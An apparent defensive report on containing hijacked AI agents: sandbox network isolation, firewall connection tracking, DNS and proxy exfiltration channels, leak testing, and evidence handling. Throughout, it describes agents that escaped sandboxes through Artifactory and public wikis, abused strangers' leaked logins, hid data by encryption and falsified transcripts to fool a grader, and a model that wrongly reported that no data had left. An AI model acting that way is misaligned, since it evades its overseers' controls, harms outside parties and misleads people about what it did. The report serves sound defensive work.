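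A proxy that reads requests can also add credentials to them. CrowdStrike does this so that keys never enter the sandboxed process. In the example, the company could store the model service's key in the proxy. A hijacked agent could still use the key by sending requests through the proxy, but it couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

The company should also consider who controls the domain names it permits. An attacker who owns a permitted name could point it at a harmless address while the proxy checks it, then at a forbidden one before the connection opens. CrowdStrike's proxy prevents this by looking up the name once and connecting only to the address it found.

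Each sandbox needs a separate login that only lets it add entries to the log collector. The collector can stamp each entry with a sequence number and arrival time, and it should limit how much each sandbox sends so that a flood of new entries doesn't push out old ones. The sandbox can also send logs without using the network, by writing them to a virtual serial port, a simple channel to the host, which then forwards them. With this setup, responders can cut all of the sandbox's network connections and still receive its logs.

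### Why the rules have to sit outside the sandbox

An agent with administrator rights can change anything in its own sandbox, including firewall rules, routes and proxy settings. Even without those rights, a script can ignore a proxy setting and try to connect directly. Neither tactic works if the host or separate network equipment enforces the rules. OpenAI's outbound controls held for this reason on July 9, although they left Artifactory reachable.

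CrowdStrike also uses the operating system's kernel on the agent's machine to limit which files and network addresses the agent's process can reach. Neither the agent nor its harness can loosen these limits during the run. But an agent could defeat them by exploiting a flaw in the kernel, so CrowdStrike relies on this control only inside a container and a virtual machine.

In a cloud, an agent may not need to break out, because anyone with the right login can change a machine's firewall rules by sending a request to the provider. AWS publishes a ready-made procedure for isolating a machine, AWSSupport-ContainEC2Instance, and warns that the permissions it needs could lead to privilege escalation. The procedure can also restore the old rules. A company must therefore prevent agents from using the login that runs the procedure, and must not give the agents' own logins those permissions.

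### OpenAI's redesign of August 2026

Before the incident, OpenAI already controlled each sandbox's network boundary separately from its container. However, the strictness of the rules varied by workload.

In the new design, high-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Together they limit which internal and external systems the code can reach. Further controls are meant to stop workloads, and any services they have taken over, from changing their own boundaries or opening new paths out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that remain reachable. It monitors permitted connections for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data.

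Two layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaving a gap and the gaps are unrelated, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Adding a 0.5 percent chance of a fault that defeats both, such as a flaw in a service that both permit, raises this to about 51 times in 10,000, nearly all of it from the shared fault. Raftari also warns that layered controls add little if several of them depend on the same service or credential.

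If both of OpenAI's layers had permitted Artifactory in July, the second layer would not have stopped the escape, so the work on shared services may matter more than the second layer. OpenAI's account describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works, and a model escaped through a DNS misconfiguration the following month. It would help to run the experiment Raftari proposes, which would attack an egress control operated from outside the research environment and a proxy operated from inside it, and count how often each one fails.

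### Why a new rule may not stop an upload

Even a correct rule can fail to stop a transfer that has already begun. Most firewalls keep a table of open connections so that replies can come back without a rule of their own. On Linux, this is known as connection tracking, and a typical Linux firewall handles each packet in this order:

```
1. If the packet belongs to a connection in the table, accept it.
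2. If it opens a new connection to a permitted address, accept it.
3. Otherwise, drop it.
```

Suppose a script in the sandbox is uploading data to an outside server when responders remove that server from the permitted addresses. The script can't open another connection to the server, but line 1 still accepts every packet on the existing one. The script can finish its upload and send anything else it finds over the same connection.

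Responders can prevent this by adding a rule above line 1 that drops the sandbox's packets. They can also delete the connection from the table. By default, Linux then treats the next packet as the start of a new connection, which the new rules block. Responders have to change the rules first, because otherwise the old rules will accept the connection again. Doing both is safest, since some hosts send established connections along a faster path that skips the rules.

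AWS security groups behave similarly. When a customer changes a rule, tracked connections continue until they time out. AWS describes these timeouts as limits on idle connections, so an upload that never pauses could continue indefinitely. At 10 MB per second, it would send 3 GB in the first five minutes. By default, an idle connection can stay open for five days on most machine types, but only 350 seconds on most of the newest generation.

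A network ACL, AWS's other kind of firewall rule, doesn't track connections, so if responders add one that blocks traffic in either direction, existing connections break immediately. But it applies to a whole subnet, so it will also cut off other machines unless each agent has its own subnet.

Another method uses an exception in AWS's connection tracking. If the rules allow all traffic in both directions, AWS generally doesn't track the connections, and it drops an untracked connection as soon as someone removes the rule that permits it. AWS re:Post's *How to isolate an EC2 instance?*, an answer on Amazon's support forum, therefore tells responders to switch the machine to a group that allows all traffic and then delete that group's rules. AWS's ready-made procedure also temporarily puts the machine in a group that allows all incoming traffic.

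This briefly opens a compromised machine to anything that can reach it. It also seems unlikely to work on connections through a NAT gateway, which private cloud machines commonly use to reach the internet, because AWS tracks those connections regardless of the rules. A network ACL on a subnet that holds only the suspect sandbox is more reliable.

Adding a new "isolation" security group to a machine's existing groups blocks nothing. AWS's *Security group rules* explains that a new group starts with a rule allowing all outbound traffic, and that AWS combines the rules of every group attached to a machine. To isolate the machine, responders have to delete the new group's outbound rule and remove every other group from the machine.

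In Kubernetes, whether a new network policy closes existing connections depends on the network software, and the Kubernetes API offers no way to check when a policy has taken effect. If tests show that connections stay open, responders can disable the pod's virtual network card from the node or, if the network software uses the node's connection-tracking table, delete the connections from that table.

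Kubernetes policies also only add permissions, so responders can't use a deny-all policy to override permissions that other policies grant. They can change the pod's labels so that the normal policies no longer select it and a prepared deny-all policy does. The deny-all policy has to exist before they change the labels, because a pod that no policy selects can send data anywhere. Changing the labels may also cause Kubernetes to start a replacement pod, since it uses labels to count how many pods are running.

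According to Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*, changes to inbound rules apply to existing connections, but changes to outbound rules affect only new ones, so they can't stop a leak over a connection that is already open. Launchpad's *Existing connections are not dropped with ovs-firewall when rule is removed* describes a similar fault in OpenStack, a free program for running private clouds. Developers changed OpenStack in 2016 to break a connection when someone removes the rule that allowed it.

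### The example agent's two policies

Suppose the example sandbox is a virtual machine on a Linux host that the company controls. The company makes three changes before any incident. It sends the agent's model requests through the egress proxy, which replaces the old web proxy. It stocks the package mirror in advance and removes the mirror's route to public registries. It also gives the sandbox a resolver that forwards nothing. The normal policy then looks like this:

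```
NORMAL POLICY for sandbox-17

host firewall
  allow   log collector      10.30.0.10   port 6514
  allow   package mirror     10.30.0.20   port 443
  allow   code repository    10.30.0.30   port 443
  allow   DNS resolver       10.30.0.53   port 53
  allow   egress proxy       10.30.0.40   port 3128
  drop and record everything else

DNS resolver
  answer for the services listed above
  refuse and record every other name

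egress proxy
  allow   sending requests to the model service (add the key here)
  allow   reading pages from two documentation sites
  refuse and record everything else

log collector
  accept new entries
  refuse to show, change or delete old ones
```

The cluster has a second firewall with its own copy of the host firewall's rules, and a different team controls it with a separate login. If someone makes a mistake on the host, the cluster firewall still blocks direct connections to the internet.

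The company writes the incident policy at the same time, as a template that needs only the sandbox's number:

```
INCIDENT POLICY for sandbox-17

host firewall, above every other rule
  allow   log collector      10.30.0.10   port 6514
  drop and record everything else, without replying

cluster firewall
  the same two rules

egress proxy and DNS resolver
  refuse sandbox-17
```

The policy identifies the collector by IP address because the sandbox can no longer look up names. The firewall doesn't reply to blocked packets, because a worm like the one Marinho analysed might treat a reply as a sign that a token has been revoked. The management channel doesn't need an exception, since responders reach the sandbox through its host.

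### The order of the changes

A script should make the changes, because typing them by hand takes longer and invites mistakes.

```
isolate(sandbox-17):
  1. tell the platform not to delete or replace the sandbox
  2. pause the sandbox, if the host can
  3. load the incident policy on the host firewall
  4. save a copy of the host's table of open connections
  5. delete the sandbox's connections from the table
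  6. load the incident policy on the cluster firewall
  7. block the sandbox at the proxy and resolver,
     and close the outside connections the proxy opened for it
  8. check that nothing leaves except log entries
     if anything does, detach the network card
  9. revoke the agent's credentials
```

If the host can pause the sandbox, someone else can revoke the credentials as soon as step 2 is done. If it can't, responders should wait until step 8 confirms the block, in case a program in the sandbox reacts.

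The script should load all of the new firewall rules at once, so that the firewall is never without rules. Step 4 copies the connection table after the block so that no data leaks during the copy. This works because blocked connections normally stay in the table long enough to copy. The copy shows which systems the sandbox was connected to, but not the final destination of a request that went through the proxy, which is in the proxy's own log.

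Step 7 is easy to forget. A request through the proxy uses two connections, one from the sandbox to the proxy and another from the proxy to the website. Cutting the first stops new data from reaching the proxy, but the proxy may already hold part of the upload, or even all of the example's 5 MB file, and could keep sending it. A script can reduce this risk by carrying out steps 3, 6 and 7 at the same time.

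AWS customers can adapt the ready-made procedure instead of writing their own. It saves the old rules, accepts an allowlist of outbound destinations, and puts the machine on standby if it belongs to a group that AWS resizes automatically. However, it runs in dry-run mode by default, so unless the responder changes that setting, it only reports what it would have done and the machine stays connected. The manual also says the optional disk image is made before containment, but lists that step after the network changes. A company should run a drill to find out which order applies, and whether making the image restarts the machine and erases its memory.

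### Changing the rules of a hosted sandbox

Companies that rent sandboxes from a provider depend on that provider's controls. Five providers describe how to change the network rules while a sandbox is running: Vercel (*Update network policy*), E2B (*Internet access*), Tensorlake (*Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*), Upstash (*Network policy*) and Novita AI (*Network*).

| Provider | What happens during a run | What responders should watch for |
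|---|---|---|
| Vercel | The new policy replaces the old one | It overwrites every earlier rule, including any exception for logs |
| E2B | The new rules replace the old ones | Permitting a site by name also opens a connection to a public DNS server |
| Tensorlake | The new policy takes effect with no gap, and a stricter one closes existing connections | Responders who need a list of open connections should save it first |
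| Upstash | The change takes effect immediately | A sandbox restored from a snapshot doesn't inherit the policy |
| Novita AI | The new rules apply to the running sandbox | An update with no allowed or denied destinations removes all restrictions |

An E2B policy that blocks everything except the log collector could still fail if it identifies the collector by name, because by default E2B then also permits all traffic, not just DNS queries, to 8.8.8.8, a DNS server run by Google. Responders can avoid this by giving the collector's numeric address. If they need the name, they have to specify an empty list of DNS servers and repeat it in every later update, because a missing list restores the default. According to E2B's *Update sandbox network*, permitted destinations always take precedence over blocked ones, so responders can't cancel a permission by adding a block.

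Upstash's rule matters most to investigators because its sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default. Restoring a snapshot of a hijacked agent without setting the network policy again puts that agent back online.

Tensorlake handles existing connections the right way for an incident. Customers of the other providers should start a long upload to their own server, change the policy, and see whether the upload stops.

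### Testing whether "offline" means offline

Anthropic's hacking evaluations went wrong because nobody had checked that the test environment was cut off from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as offline, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied it, had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic found the incidents only after it began reviewing old runs on July 23.

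The false description may have made the harm worse. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Early in the run, the model recognized that this would be a real attack on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation. This was partly because it didn't recognize the certificate authorities securing its connections, although they were genuine. An egress proxy that decrypts traffic also relies on an unfamiliar certificate authority, so it could give an agent the same false impression.

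Reading transcripts is a poor way to find an open connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. If it had read a random thousand of them, its chance of including any of the six would have been about 4 percent. Trying once to reach an outside server from the test environment would probably have revealed the fault before the first run, whether or not a model ever used the connection. Anthropic concludes that careful checks of every internet path beforehand, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

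According to Raftari, Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it found only when it examined sessions that the first review had left out. Google's Gemini also got into the systems of three real organizations in May, during an evaluation by Irregular in a supposedly closed environment. Little technical detail about Google's case is public, and it may have had a different cause.

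For the example agent, the company should run these tests on a disposable sandbox with the same policies:

| Test | Result if the boundary works | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contact an outside test server by numeric address, over IPv4 and IPv6 | The server receives nothing, and the host records the attempt | A missing rule or a forgotten route |
| Look up a new name in a domain the company owns | The domain's DNS server receives no query | A resolver that forwards names |
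| Begin a long upload through the proxy, then apply the incident policy | The receiving server stops getting data | A rule that affects only new connections, or a proxy that keeps sending |
| Under the incident policy, contact the code repository and a neighbouring sandbox | Both attempts fail | A rule that permits too much internal traffic |
| Send a log entry, then try to read and delete it | The entry arrives, and the other attempts fail | A log login with too many permissions |
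| As administrator, delete the sandbox's own firewall rules and add a default route, then repeat the first test | The server still receives nothing | Enforcement inside the sandbox |
| Restart the sandbox and repeat every test | The results are the same | Rules that disappear after a restart |

The upload test needs a temporary proxy rule that permits the test server. Before running the tests, testers should also check that each test server is reachable from a machine with internet access, because a leaking sandbox will appear to pass if the server is down.

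During a real incident, responders shouldn't run these tests inside the compromised sandbox, since that would change the evidence. Instead, they can monitor the sandbox's network card from the host and check that it sends packets only to the log collector.

The tests are quick enough to run automatically before each job and at intervals during it, as Raftari recommends. Siddik also recommends that operators list every tool, credential and exit route before a run, so they know what to test.

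These tests find configuration mistakes like Irregular's, but they wouldn't have found the flaws in Artifactory, because an ordinary request to it would have looked harmless. Finding that kind of weakness requires attacking the permitted services. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly, along with automatic probes that check whether its controls still work. A smaller company could at least have a security tester attack each service on its allowlist, and repeat this whenever it adds one.

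## Whether data can still leave through the permitted connections

Data can still get out through a firewall that enforces its allowlist perfectly, because a permitted service may pass on what it receives. Selective isolation is therefore safe only if none of the connections it leaves open can carry data to an outsider. Most of the public evidence on this comes from OpenAI, whose systems leaked data in 2026 through connections meant for looking up domain names, installing software and reading web pages.

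### Name resolution

ChatGPT can run code in a container that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access, but the container could still look up domain names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), a security vendor's report, shows that these lookups could carry data out. In one demonstration, a user gave lab results to a customized version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, and the user saw no warning.

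When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. Check Point Research explains that the model assumed the container couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognize that data had left. An agent's assurance that it sent nothing is therefore weak evidence.

The connection also let an outsider send commands into the container and get the results back without involving the model or its safety checks. For the example agent, cutting off the model service might therefore not be enough. If the DNS resolver stayed open, an attacker could direct the sandbox from outside in the model's place.

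OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. The fix did not prevent the DNS escape of September 20, which happened in a different environment. ChatGPT's container normally used name lookups, whereas the September escape came from a mistake in the settings. A company that has closed this route in one environment still has to check all the others.

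The repair is a resolver that forwards nothing, and during an incident responders can block even that.

### What a rate limit protects

Some companies can't stop forwarding lookups and may instead limit how many they forward. Real figures vary, but suppose each lookup can carry 100 bytes and the sandbox holds the 5 MB customer file and a 40-byte access key. Sending out the file would take 50,000 lookups, while the key would fit in one.

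| Limit on queries | Time to send the 5 MB file | Queries needed for the 40-byte key |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a second | About 42 minutes | 1 |
| 1 a second | About 14 hours | 1 |
| 1 a minute | About 35 days | 1 |

Sending a file of *S* bytes takes *S*/(*br*) seconds, where *b* is the number of bytes per query and *r* is the number of queries per second. Compression shortens this time. If the customer records shrink to a quarter of their size, as plain text often does, sending them at 20 queries a second takes about ten minutes.

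A rate limit gives responders more time to act. In the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to investigate a severe alert, an agent sending 20 queries a second could send out 3.6 MB, or 72 percent of the uncompressed file. At one query a second, it could send 180 KB, or 3.6 percent, which is still 900 customers' records if each record takes 200 bytes.

A cap on the total number of queries is stronger, because waiting doesn't help the agent. With 100 queries for the whole run, it could send at most 10,000 bytes, or 50 customer records. But the cap has to cover all the company's agents together. If 500 agents each had a share of the file and could send one query a second, they would finish sending the file in 100 seconds.

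No practical rate limit protects the key, because the first query can carry all of it, but responders can make a stolen key useless by revoking it. Rate limits therefore protect large files, and revocation protects credentials. Neither measure protects short facts that can't be revoked, such as the diagnosis in Check Point Research's demonstration. If the sandbox holds facts like that, responders have to close the connection.

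### Internal services with their own way out

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, the same kind of service as the package mirror in the example. OpenAI calls this a "transitive" path, meaning the sandbox has no direct route to the internet but can reach something that does.

Such a path can carry far more data than name lookups can. On July 12, agents used Artifactory to bring a 731 MB private dataset into OpenAI's environment, almost 150 times the size of the customer file. That transfer was inbound, but agents also sent Artifactory's signing key out to an external site. A limit that makes a 5 MB transfer very slow would also make a package mirror useless for normal use, since software libraries are often larger than 5 MB.

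OpenAI now uses technical controls to stop high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems. These workloads may use only a cached service that particular workflows need. Other research workloads can fetch live pages through the same service, but only if OpenAI approves it case by case. For the example agent, the equivalent fix is a mirror that the company stocks in advance and that has no outside route.

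Even that mirror could pass the customer file to another sandbox, as Artifactory passed messages between OpenAI's agents. If the second sandbox has internet access, the file can leave from there. To prevent this, the company has to stop sandboxes from writing anything to the mirror that other sandboxes can read. The problem also occurs outside package services. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a hidden command channel between different accounts inside ChatGPT's sandbox.

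An agent with the right credentials may also be able to create a new way in or out. On July 19, OpenAI's agents set up public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed a small part of its research infrastructure. The next day it added controls to stop anyone from creating more there. A company that checks only the routes it built would miss this kind of opening.

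### Web access meant only for reading

Agents can leak data through web access that is supposed to be read-only. Companies often let agents read web pages but not post anything, because they assume that reading can't leak data. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks with this kind of access found that they could edit DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. They used it to exchange answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

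Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traces the fault to an assumption that a request to read a page can't change it. Websites are supposed to work that way, but some old software doesn't. He gives these dates from the report by the researchers who found the activity, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen:

- **May 11:** Agents make test edits on another wiki's practice page.
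- **May 24:** They begin posting on DSEWiki.
- **June 2:** A moderator notices the posts and removes them.
- **June 16:** Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **June 22:** Activity stops, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

News accounts of the researchers' report give different totals. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) gives more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) gives about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DSEWiki and about 18,000 posts on all the sites the researchers examined. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DSEWiki, probably because it assigned the combined total to one site.

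The number of agents is less certain. Ars Technica counts 3,700 different names that the agents gave themselves, but an agent can use more than one name, and agents can share names.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong. Many of them used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and according to eSecurity Planet, 98.5 percent of the suspected edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI has since acknowledged the "wiki incident". It classed the episode as misaligned model behaviour rather than a security incident, because nobody's systems had been breached in the usual sense. A company worried about leaks should treat it as both, because the agents were publishing text where anyone could read it.

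The published accounts describe test answers and technical advice, and don't mention customer data. But the connection could have carried the example's customer file. At 400 characters each, the 13,000 edits in the busiest week would have held 5.2 MB.

Blocking the affected sites wouldn't solve the problem. Reuters later reported traces of the agents on at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Nobody would have thought to put these on a blocklist. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding more affected sites a week after the first report.

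A short allowlist of well-known sites is safer, but some of those sites also accept edits. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, an AI consultant's blog post (Januschewsky, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation reported on October 5 that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and attacked a shared note-taking tool. Wikimedia discovered this without being told by OpenAI. A company that allowed access to Wikipedia as a harmless reference work would have left agents a way to send data out through edits.

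An agent can reveal data even to a website that nobody can edit, because the site's operator sees which pages the agent requests. Filters can reduce this leak but can't eliminate it as long as the requests reach an outside server. Stopping it completely requires giving the agent stored copies of the pages it needs, on a company server that fetches nothing on demand.

### Permitted sites where strangers have accounts

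A company may have to let its agent upload files to an outside service with thousands of other customers, such as a code-hosting site or cloud storage. If the allowlist names only the service, the agent can upload to any account it has a login for, including an attacker's.

OpenAI's agents did this with logins that strangers had accidentally made public. On May 26, they found six such logins for Hugging Face, a permitted site that accepted uploads. They used the logins through WebCache, the service that gave some research workloads controlled access to the web. OpenAI records the first file written to an outside account at 20:04 UTC. By 20:54, the agents had their own relay running on Hugging Face that gave them access to other sites, and they were using it to search Google.

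Between July 9 and 13, agents also kept stolen credentials and attack files in a stranger's account on another storage platform, which OpenAI doesn't name. The agents didn't break into the platform itself, so its operator had little reason to notice.

A filter that inspects uploads for sensitive text helps only against an agent that doesn't disguise the data. During the July break-in, one agent encrypted a 16 MB private archive before uploading it to a public dataset on Hugging Face, so a filter looking for the archive's contents would have found nothing.

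The wiki agents' web proxy seems to have had a similar weakness. Willison infers that it blocked uploads except to a few approved destinations, including Microsoft's cloud storage, and that an agent used this exception to reach an unapproved service. He wonders why the agents needed to write to cloud storage at all.

To fix this, the proxy should check where each connection actually goes and permit only the company's own account on that service. It can enforce the account rule by removing any login the agent supplies and adding the company's. If the proxy can't read encrypted requests, it can't change the login, and the company should block all uploads to the service.

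The same weakness could affect the model service. If the provider accepts requests under any customer's key, a hijacked agent might use the attacker's key to send the customer file to the attacker's account. A proxy that replaces the key with the company's own prevents this, but it doesn't stop the file from reaching the provider under the company's account.

### The management channel

Responders need the management channel, so they will be more reluctant to close it than any other permitted connection. But on July 19, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, or say what the credentials would have let them do.

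The harm from a stolen sensor credential depends on its permissions. If it only allows a sensor to submit its own reports, a thief could mislead responders with false ones. If it also allows the holder to read other machines' reports or send those machines commands, the thief could use the monitoring tool to collect data from across the company. The fix is to give each sensor its own credential, limited to submitting reports, and to replace every credential after a theft like this one.

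Some management channels also lead outside the company. Microsoft Defender, for example, keeps an isolated machine connected to Microsoft's cloud. Other customers use that cloud too, so a company should ask its vendor whether a program on an isolated machine could send data over that connection to another customer's account.

The log collector needs a similar check. It is internal in the example, but many companies forward their logs to an outside analysis service or send email alerts that quote log entries. A script could write customer records into the log, and the collector would then send them out. Responders should stop the collector from forwarding the suspect sandbox's entries until someone has looked at them.

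AI tools that read the logs create another risk. The compromised agent controls the text of some entries and could include an instruction aimed at whatever model reads them. If that model belongs to an agent with web access or email, the instruction might lead it to send out data from anywhere in the logs. An agent that analyses evidence should therefore have no outside connections except to its own model, which should preferably run on the company's own servers.

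Managing the sandbox through its host avoids most of these problems, but responders can rarely do the same with a laptop.

### Which exceptions responders can make safe

A connection is safe to keep if no outsider can receive or observe anything that the sandbox controls. Slowing the connection or filtering its contents doesn't satisfy this condition. On this basis, responders could treat the example's connections as follows:

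| Connection | Can the company make it safe? | What it needs | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log collector | Yes | Add-only access, with forwarding on hold | A flaw in the collector's software |
| Management through the host | Yes | No login or network shared with the sandbox | An agent that escapes to the host |
| DNS resolver | Yes | Answers for permitted services only, and forwards nothing | A configuration mistake |
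| Package mirror | Mostly | Packages stocked in advance, no outside route, no writing by sandboxes | A flaw like those in Artifactory |
| Internal code repository | Only for reading | No changes accepted from the sandbox | Weak read permissions that expose other code |
| Websites | Only as stored copies | A company server that fetches nothing on demand | A flaw in that server |
| Outside storage | Partly | A proxy that permits only the company's account | Misuse of that account, or sharing its files publicly |
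| Model service | No, if an outside provider runs it | A proxy that replaces the key can limit the leak to the provider | The provider receives whatever the agent sends |

This supports keeping only the log collector and, where necessary, the management channel.

If the agent processes payments and the company can't interrupt that service, the agent may need a live connection to a bank, an outside party that sees what the sandbox sends. The company can reduce the risk by having a separate program check that each payment request contains only the expected fields with plausible values. The agent could still hide a little data in those fields, but only the bank would receive it, and to read it an attacker would need access to the bank's records or to an account that the payments reach.

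### Testing the boundary with a capable agent

The best way to find out whether the permitted connections leak data is to attack them with an AI agent at least as capable as the one the company plans to run. OpenAI recommends running these attacks continuously, because changes that each look harmless can combine over days or weeks to open a gap.

In the July incident, a weaker test using only the three outside requests that failed on July 6 would have led a company to declare the rebuilt Artifactory safe, but agents escaped through it less than two days later.

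To test the example sandbox convincingly, testers would put an invented customer file and a fake key in a disposable copy of it, then instruct an agent to get them out. They should give the agent administrator rights in the sandbox and a description of the network. They should also let it work and reason at length, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked.

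The test should include several agents at once and let them exchange whatever messages they can. METR (2026), which investigated the July incident without payment from OpenAI, describes agents joining the attack after they came across the shared message board. A test with one isolated agent would miss weaknesses that a group can find by sharing partial discoveries.

The testers need to watch for the fake data outside the company, because they may not recognize a leak in their own logs. They can open accounts on each permitted service and run test servers that record any contact. The fake key should set off an alarm if anyone tries to use it. No single alarm covers every destination, so a test that detects no leak is weaker evidence than one that detects a leak.

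Testers should also leave a known gap open in some of the runs. If the agents find it in 45 of 50 runs, their failure to find another gap is some evidence that no similar one exists. If they find it in only 10, they may be poor at searching. The known gap should resemble a realistic flaw, because finding an open port is weak evidence that the agents could have found the flaws in Artifactory.

The company would need about 300 independent runs without a leak to be 95 percent confident that the chance of a leak is below 1 percent per run. Runs aren't independent if the agents share notes. A newer model may also find a way to leak data that the tested model missed, so the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the network.

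The test could cause an incident, because an agent that succeeds reaches the outside world. It should run without real data or working logins, behind a second boundary that lets traffic reach only the testers' own servers. Testers can also put stand-ins for the permitted outside services behind that boundary. These precautions make the test less realistic, but OpenAI's evaluations in July show the risk of testing agents' hacking skills with only one weak point between them and the internet.

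The incident policy is easier to defend than the normal one because it cuts off the model service and leaves only the scripts that the agent has already started. The company should test it in the same order as a real incident, by letting the agents prepare under the normal policy without a time limit, applying the incident policy without warning, and checking whether anything they left running can still get the fake file out.

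## Which evidence survives, and whether it can be trusted

Cutting off all network access does little harm to an investigation if the most important evidence is already outside the machines that responders disconnect. Two investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one by Hugging Face itself and one by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, relied mostly on records from outside those machines. But agents could reach some of the places where the records were stored, and some entries were false when they were written.

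### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. It reconstructed them from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox, rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, that the agents had taken over as a base for the attack. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a security vendor, Hugging Face also used its own logs.

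The agents spent only about two and a half of those four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Its servers couldn't have recorded what the agents did at Modal beforehand, so the outside logs were essential. The company would still have had this evidence if it had disconnected its servers at the first alert. However, no company can count on finding an attacker's logs on somebody else's machine.

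Those logs also need checking, because the agents had administrator rights in the Modal sandbox and could have changed files there. Hugging Face could check them against its own logs only for actions that reached its servers, not for actions that stayed at Modal. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

Even with this much detail, Hugging Face didn't know on July 16 which model was behind the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI reports that, besides the stolen logins, Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the stranger's storage account that OpenAI's agents had used.

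Some of the evidence was public. The agents stored working files in two public repositories on Hugging Face, and the vendor's monitoring service automatically listed 544 of them and retrieved 510. They include attack tools, command output and stolen files, but the upload times span less than nine hours of the campaign. *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a public statistics repository also captured some of the agents' attack code.

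Another LessWrong post, *public evidence of the openai huggingface ai attack*, complains that AI companies had removed all traces of such attacks from the internet before announcing them. The captured files show that some traces survived. There was also a good reason to remove them, because the investigation of the statistics repository found keys that were still public. Responders should save a copy of such files, then have the originals taken down.

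### Why Hugging Face used its own model

Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log because people would have needed days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

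Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own servers, so the attack data, including the credentials it contained, never left the company. The example company has the same reason to use a local model. If its responders sent the agent's transcript to an outside service for analysis, they could leak the customer records themselves.

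METR's team also ran into OpenAI's filters until OpenAI let it use a model without them. Few companies could arrange that in the first hours of an incident, so Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a local model beforehand. Hugging Face says its own analysis took hours instead of days, but its disclosure doesn't include an error rate.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR researchers studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the team estimated that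 it could see only a little over 90 percent of that activity. Some gaps came from containers resetting, and some transcripts seemed to end early.

The copy of the message board is harder to trust. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory. The team had no transcripts from July 19, so it couldn't check whether agents had edited or deleted messages that day. The team thinks this is unlikely, because earlier attempts had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

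Analysing the records added uncertainty. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The team found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Hugging Face avoided using an attacking model only by luck, because it didn't yet know which models were involved. When responders know which model the compromised agent used, they should analyse its records with a model from a different developer. People should still read the original entries behind the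 most important conclusions.

The team couldn't run the model behind the other 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was sensible containment, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could replay the agents' decisions. If OpenAI still has the encrypted copy, it could allow replays later under strict isolation.

### False entries in an intact log

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command or result wasn't the real one. The true share is probably higher, because the team's automated search missed some cases. All the falsifications the search found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they expected to read their transcripts, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one.

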